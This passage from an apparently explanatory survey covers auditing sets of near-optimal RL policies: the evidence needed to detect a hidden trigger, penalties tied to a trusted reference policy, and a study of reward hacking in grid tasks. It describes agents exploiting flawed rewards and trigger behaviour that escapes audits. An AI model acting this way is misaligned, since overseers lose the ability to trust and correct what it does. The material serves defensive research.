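The audit is fast because each answer can rule out a large share of the remaining routes. Half of the 3,432 routes on the 8×8 grid start by going right and half by going down, so the first answer eliminates 1,716. The signatures are far from sparse, and with b at 1,716 or more, the earlier limit would allow 90% success after two queries. A 4×4 grid has only 20 routes and takes 6 queries, while the 8×8 grid takes 14.

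A large near-optimal set therefore doesn't make auditing hard by itself. In the same set of driving policies, a habit of driving close to other cars would show up on most trips, whereas a dangerous reaction to one rare road layout might take a long search to find. Secondary objectives such as human-likeness usually describe broad habits, so a developer can probably confirm that a policy has the desired property much more easily than rule out rare faults.

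### When each observation is noisy

In the examples so far, one query reveals the exact probability of every action in a state. A real auditor often sees only one action at a time, and a policy may behave slightly differently at a trigger while taking only actions it also takes elsewhere.

Suppose an agent has at most one trigger that changes its behavior, the trigger could be in any of M places, and an auditor wants to know whether it exists. Only observations at the trigger's location are informative. If the auditor has no idea where that is, about one observation in M falls there, and each of these provides evidence equal to β, the KL divergence between ordinary and altered behavior. After n observations, the auditor has about nβ/M of evidence on average, so a reliable test needs on the order of M/β observations.

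Shihab and colleagues' table includes a case with 1,024 possible places and a trigger that raises the probability of an action from 50% to 52%. They put the number of observations needed on the order of 2,560,000. For the same case, the inequality in their proof gives a minimum of about 1.1 million if the rates of false alarms and missed triggers add up to at most one third. A cautious method that scans all the places would need about 89 million.

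The number of observations needed falls quickly as the change in behavior gets larger. If the trigger raised the probability to 58% instead, the scale would be 160,000, or 16 times smaller. Shihab and colleagues also trained agents to move through a simulated maze and measured how much their actions varied. With 80 possible places, detecting a small shift in the agent's action would take about 4,000 observations, but a shift five times as large would take about 160. These are calculations from the formula, and the researchers don't present them as proof that such environments are hard to audit.

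### How far the result reaches

The unusual action in the branch example is harmless because it changes neither the reward nor the next state. Shihab and colleagues designed it this way to isolate the problem of finding information. Real harm usually has visible consequences, such as damage or complaints, which may help an investigator find the cause, but only after the harm has happened.

The auditor in these results also sees only actions. An auditor with access to a model's internals could use a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity. In Srivastava's analysis, the number of samples needed then depends on the probe's accuracy rather than on how rare the trigger is in testing. But this assumes that the auditor knows the probe's error rates and has inputs from actual use, and an auditor with such inputs could often look for the harm directly.

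Whether selecting for a secondary objective makes a hidden harm more likely depends on how the harm is related to the secondary score, as discussed earlier. The theorem does not show that selection has this effect. In the branch example, every policy has exactly one unusual branch, so any method of choosing between them leads to the same amount of unusual behavior. Selection can even make auditing easier if it leaves fewer policies that the developer might deploy.

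### Staying close to a trusted reference

One remedy uses this last possibility. The developer chooses a trusted reference policy π₀ and subtracts a penalty for distance from it:

$$\text{penalized value}=V^{\pi}-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_0}).$$

Shihab and colleagues assume that the reference has the best possible value, V*. Its distance from itself is zero, so its penalized value is also V*. Any policy whose penalized value is within α of this must satisfy

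$$V^{\pi}-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}\ge V^{*}-\alpha .$$

Since no policy has a value above V*, the penalty can't be larger than α, so the distance is at most α/λ. If λ is at least αH, all the remaining policies are within 1/H of the reference, and the capacity falls to zero.

To check this, Shihab and colleagues listed all 252 shortest routes across a 6×6 grid. The reference went right five times and then down five times, and α was 0.01.

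| Penalty weight λ | Maximum distance | Routes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 252 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

With a weight of 0.10, only the reference route remains. This does not lower the return, because all the routes were equally good. A bonus for random behavior, which is common in reinforcement learning, would not separate these routes, because none of them is random.

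The theorem guarantees only that a policy is close to the reference, so the reference has to be safe. If the reference route passes through a place where the agent endangers people, the penalty removes the 251 alternatives and keeps the dangerous route. If the reference is safe, a policy within α/λ of it can spend at most α/λ more of its discounted time on any harmful action than the reference does. Even at zero capacity, this bound allows one disastrous action at the start of every run.

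The reference also has to perform well. If its value is κ below the best, the same argument gives a maximum distance of (α + κ)/λ. With α at 0.01 and λ at 0.10, a shortfall of 0.05 raises the maximum distance from 0.1 to 0.6, which is a weak guarantee. The developer could increase λ, but this makes it harder to improve on the reference. On Shihab and colleagues' scale, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving a share of time to better actions can raise the value by at most that share. With λ above 1, the penalty for leaving the reference therefore always exceeds the gain, so training can only copy the reference.

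### When no penalty weight works

Developers often have a reference policy that is safe but mediocre. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested a defense against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is defined. The defense penalizes the distance between the occupancy measures of the trained policy and the reference policy. It could prevent reward hacking while still allowing the trained policy to earn a higher true reward than the reference policy.

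Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, found that this often cannot work. An invented example shows why:

| Policy | Measured return | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Safe reference | 50 | 0 |
| Intended improvement | 70 | 10 |
| Exploits the flaw | 100 | 12 |

No penalty weight selects the intended policy, because that policy beats the reference only if the weight is below 2 and beats the exploiting policy only if the weight is above 15. The developer gets the exploiting policy with a small weight and the reference with a large one.

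Opryshko and colleagues checked for this problem in four small grid tasks, with ten training runs for each. In one task, an agent earns 1 point per step for diamonds and loses 1 for rocks, but a switch makes the measured reward for rocks jump to 10. They compared a safe reference, a policy trained on the flawed reward and one trained on the true reward. They used two measures of distance and two ways of turning the trained networks into policies, so the results are ranges:

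| Task | Runs in which some weight favored the intended policy |
|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 40–100% |
| Box Moving | 0–60% |
| Tomato Watering | 0–30% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% |

The comparison covers only these three policies. Training with the penalty might have found a fourth that beat the reference without exploiting the flaw. Still, the results show that the penalty's success depends on the task. It works best when the intended improvement is much closer to the reference than the exploit is.

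Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a reference policy. For each new experience, the method simulates further training with and without it, then scores both resulting policies using the agent's current estimate of reward. The agent discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In seven simulated tasks, this worked about as well as training on the true reward. The method needs initial data free of exploits, and it can't detect a harm that the reward estimate leaves out.

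### Identical behavior, different internals

Even if an auditor could check every state an agent reaches, the agent might still fail when its environment changes. Gross and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated taxi that has to complete five passenger trips without running out of fuel. They trained 100 neural networks to copy an optimal policy's choices, changing only the random seed. They then used a model checker, a program that calculates exactly which states a policy can reach and how likely each outcome is.

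Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. All 82 have the same footprint, so occupancy capacity would count them as one kind of behavior. But they did not all weight their inputs the same way; for example, some relied more on the fuel level and others more on the taxi's position.

The researchers then gave five of these identical policies more jobs. The table shows how likely each one was to complete them all.

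| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

No test on five jobs could have revealed that the second policy would cope better than the third. One likely reason for the failures is that the networks take the number of completed jobs as an input, and training never included values this high. Gross and colleagues did not test whether differences in how the networks weighted their inputs predicted which would fail first, so an auditor can't yet use those differences to choose between the networks.

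Combining the policies helped somewhat. A majority vote among the five always completed seven jobs but never eight. Choosing correctly among the actions that at least one of the five would take completed all ten jobs every time, but finding the right choices required the model checker and an exact model of the new task. That search covered 6,209 states, compared with 72,064 for a search through all possible actions.

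### Switching models after a failure

If an audit or an accident reveals a fault in a model, the developer can switch to another model from the near-optimal set, which avoids the delay and cost of training a new one. Hsu and colleagues studied switching models as a defense against adversarial attacks, which make small changes to inputs to cause errors.

The replacement helps only if its predictions differ from the original's on the attacked inputs. If the original gets 44% of those inputs right, a replacement that differs on only 5% of them can get at most 49% right. In experiments with decision trees, an attack on the best tree generally did less damage to trees whose predictions differed more often from the best tree's. The relationship was strong on four of six datasets and weaker on the other two.

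Hsu and colleagues also attacked ten near-optimal image classifiers, one at a time. The classifiers averaged 97.3% accuracy on unaltered photographs. Under attack, the targeted model's accuracy fell to 44.0%, while the other nine averaged 61.7%. Switching from the targeted model to another therefore recovered about 18 of the 53 percentage points lost. The models shared most of their network, which may be why the attacks affected all ten.

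An attacker can also target the replacement. Hsu and colleagues attacked decision trees from three datasets. When they attacked one tree at a time, changing one feature per person cut accuracy by at least 60% for every tree but one. Attacking several varied trees at once was harder, and the attack did less damage to each tree as the number of trees grew.

A developer switches policies after finding a fault, so switching does not reduce the work of finding one. The replacement may have a different fault that nobody has found, and the developer would have to audit it as well. In the branch example, every other policy in the set also has an unusual branch, so switching only moves the unusual behavior somewhere else.

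A developer who releases many models also creates a privacy risk. Each model reflects the training data slightly differently, so someone who combines them can learn more about the data than they could from any one model. Hsu and colleagues trained decision trees on samples of 100 records, then tried to reconstruct the records from up to 200 trees, and the reconstructions became more accurate with more trees. Trees that disagreed with one another revealed more than trees similar to the best one, so the variety that makes switching between models useful also exposes more of the training data.

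Learning about the data as a whole is different from learning whether a particular person's record was in it. Changing one record out of n changes any model's error rate by at most 1/n, so a near-optimal model stays in the set if the tolerance widens by 2/n. With 100,000 records, 2/n is 0.002 percentage points, so one person's record has almost no effect on which models are near-optimal. With 100 records, 2/n is 2 percentage points, which can change the set considerably. This argument does not formally guarantee privacy, even for large datasets.

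Hsu and colleagues suggest that organizations stop releasing models when the error in reconstructing the data falls too far below a baseline, or earlier if further models add little robustness. With an illustrative limit of a 35% fall in error, this rule allowed 2 trees for COMPAS and 12 for a diabetes dataset. The 35% limit alone would have allowed 120 trees for the diabetes data, but robustness leveled off much sooner. They also suggest that organizations keep a varied set of models for internal use and limit how many they disclose.
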